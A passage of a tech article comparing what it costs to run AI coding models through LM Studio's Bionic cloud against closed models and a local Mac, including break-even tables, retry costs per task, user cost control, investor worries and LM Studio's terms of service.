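Open models aren't always cheaper than closed ones. In this example, K3 costs almost 50% more than GPT-6.1 Sol. LM Studio hosts its models in the United States, and OpenAI adds 10% for processing in a chosen region, but that would raise Sol's cost only to about 86 dollars, still less than K3's.

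### Buying a computer instead

Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, so few people could avoid its price by running it at home. Running Qwen3.8-27B on a Mac with 48 GB of memory is more realistic.

If such a Mac costs 2,700 dollars and lasts three years, it works out at 75 dollars a month, ignoring resale value. At roughly the speeds ANEMLL measured for Splash (400 tokens per second for reading and 44 for writing), the example month would take about 26 hours of computing, assuming the cache works as well as it does in the cloud. If the Mac draws 100 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power for those hours would cost about 50 cents.

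The computer therefore costs about 75.50 dollars for the month, almost twelve times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash. To find the break-even point, divide the computer's 75 dollars by the difference between the cloud cost and the electricity cost for one example month, then multiply by 100 million tokens:

| Cloud model replaced | Break-even input per month |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.27 billion tokens |
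| GLM-5.3 | 320 million tokens |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97 million tokens |
| Kimi K3 | 66 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 million tokens |

The last rows make the Mac look better than it is, because Qwen3.8-27B can't do everything that K3 or Opus 5.5 can. GLM-5.3-Flash is a fairer comparison, though with 320 billion parameters it is probably stronger than Qwen3.8-27B. The Mac would have to run for about 11 hours every day to break even against GLM-5.3-Flash.

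If the user needs a new computer anyway, only the extra memory counts towards the cost of running the model. If that memory costs 400 dollars, it adds about 11 dollars a month, and the break-even point against GLM-5.3-Flash falls to about 190 million tokens. Someone who already owns a suitable machine pays only for electricity, but still saves just 6 dollars in the example month compared with using GLM-5.3-Flash. Privacy is therefore usually a better reason than money to run a model locally.

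### When a cheap model fails

A model that costs less per token can still cost more per finished task. *GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about two closed models. It recommends the cheaper Sol for routine coding, but says Opus may be worth using for difficult jobs where a bad run could waste a lot of someone's time.

This can be applied to Bionic by dividing the example month into 100 tasks. With 80% of the input cached, one attempt costs $0.064 with GLM-5.3-Flash and $1.56 with Opus 5.5. On the DeepSWE benchmark, Flash solved 63.4% of tasks in Z.ai's tests, and Opus 5.5 solved 74.2% in Moonshot's. If every retry had the same chance of success, finishing all 100 tasks would take 158 attempts with Flash, costing about $10, and 135 with Opus, costing about $210.

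A model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so retries don't work quite like that. A better plan is to try Flash first and give its failures, about 37 tasks, to Opus. The whole month would cost around $64, compared with $156 for using Opus from the start. But the tasks Flash fails would be the harder ones, so Opus would probably solve fewer than 74% of them.

The cost of a programmer's time affects the comparison much more than the cost of retries. Flash saves about 150 dollars over Opus but fails about 11 more tasks, so it saves almost 14 dollars per extra failure. If the programmer's time is worth 60 dollars an hour, Flash stops being cheaper once each extra failure takes more than about 14 minutes to find and deal with. Finding a failure can take seconds if a test catches it, or a whole afternoon if it's a subtle bug.

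With a local model, a retry costs almost nothing in money. However, each attempt would take the Mac in this example about 16 minutes.

Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tests described earlier, GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million tokens per solved task, while Kimi K3 used 1.3 million in the Pi harness. With the example's mix of cached input, new input and output, GLM-5.3 would cost about $0.85 per solved task and K3 about $1.45. K3 would therefore cost less than twice as much per solved task, even though it costs almost five times as much per token.

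### How much control users have

The "better cost control" that LM Studio promised at launch depends on users picking a suitable model for each task. In the example, K3 costs 18 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash. Users can also save tokens by lowering the reasoning effort, although Z.ai recommends setting GLM-5.3 to its highest level for difficult coding.

Prices have also improved for users. According to 9to5Mac, the other models in Bionic's cloud cost at least $3.48 per million output tokens in July. GLM-5.3, which is better than any GLM model available then, now costs $2.20.

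Spending is harder for users to track. Bionic shows total credit use for the last 30 days, but no fixed cost per task. To price a task, the user has to note the total, run the task with no other cloud sessions open, refresh the page and subtract the old total from the new one. The result may still be slightly off, because LM Studio warns in its terms that usage figures are approximate and can arrive late. Prepaid credits do at least limit spending.

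Many users also don't know enough to choose the right model. Someone who assumes the largest open model is cheaper than a closed one would pick K3 over GPT-6.1 Sol and pay more. The claim of better cost control is therefore true for people who compare prices and check their usage, but Bionic could do much more to help everyone else.

Some of this control exists outside Bionic too. Doubleword's *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists the same input and output prices as LM Studio for immediate answers, and about half as much for work that can wait. Together AI, another hosting company, charges twice LM Studio's prices for new input and output with GLM-5.3. But it offers Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, at $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than K3's July price in Bionic.

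### Investors and the cloud

On launch day, several commenters in minimaxir's thread were more worried about the business than about the prices. One, codazoda, had just moved from Ollama to LM Studio, partly out of concern about a change in business model, and now saw LM Studio selling cloud models too. In reply, docheinestages wrote that any company with venture capital "will eventually pivot". Another commenter, woadwarrior01, argued that investors expect very large returns, and that a cloud service is the only visible way for a company that makes free local software to produce them.

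Burowski's own comment in the thread could be read as support for this view. Although free samples are ordinary marketing, he offered free credits for the paid service to anyone who wanted to try Bionic with GLM 5.2 or Kimi.

Others in the thread were less worried. Dofm, the user who was willing to pay for a closed program, wrote that "sooner or later people need to make an income somewhere". Freehorse doubted that the company would turn to the cloud, because it had no advantage over the many companies already selling inference. Freehorse thought it was more likely to help businesses run models on their own machines, or to sell itself to a company that makes open models.

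The prices support part of freehorse's argument. Element Labs relies on outside companies for at least some of its inference, and it charges no more for GLM-5.3-Flash than Doubleword does, so it probably earns little on each token. Subscriptions may be more profitable, because unused allowances don't normally carry over to the next month. But the company doesn't publish its revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from the cloud.

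Element Labs can also earn money from local use. In 2025, LM Studio wrote that a growing number of Fortune 500 companies and universities used its enterprise plan, and announced a self-serve plan for teams that wanted to share settings privately. LM Link's device limits are another way to charge for local use, although five devices are enough for most people.

So far, there's little sign that LM Studio is neglecting local users. Since September it has added two engines for Macs, Splash and oMLX, which make local models faster but earn the company nothing directly. In November it added a filter to the model menu that can show only local models and remembers the user's choice. Making cloud models so easy to hide suggests that the company isn't trying to push everyone to its cloud.

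Ollama also introduced paid cloud tiers, so codazoda's worry applied to both programs. *LM Studio vs Ollama* (Ganglani, 2026) describes these tiers and argues that the two programs have grown so alike that every older comparison is wrong. In January 2026, Ollama's free plan already allowed light use of one cloud model at a time, whereas Bionic's free plan lists no cloud models. Ollama Pro allowed three models at a time for day-to-day work, and Max allowed five or more for heavy use such as coding agents. These limits are as vague as LM Studio's, but Ollama was clearer about local use, stating that running models on the user's own hardware is "always unlimited".

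### What the terms guarantee

LM Studio's terms contain no such assurance. Brethof AI warned in its *LM Studio desktop app review*, last checked in October, that the LM Studio app was free only under the maker's licence and that some features might cost extra.

The terms of 23 August allow people to use the software for personal or internal business purposes, but they don't guarantee that this will stay free. LM Studio may charge for "certain features", which the terms don't specify, and may add or remove features. It can also change the price of paid features, with notice where the law requires it. Subscribers can cancel at any time and keep access until the end of the billing period, but they normally get no refund.

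Element Labs can also end the agreement by giving notice. The user must then stop using the software and erase every copy. This doesn't apply to downloaded models, because the terms leave those to their makers' separate licences.
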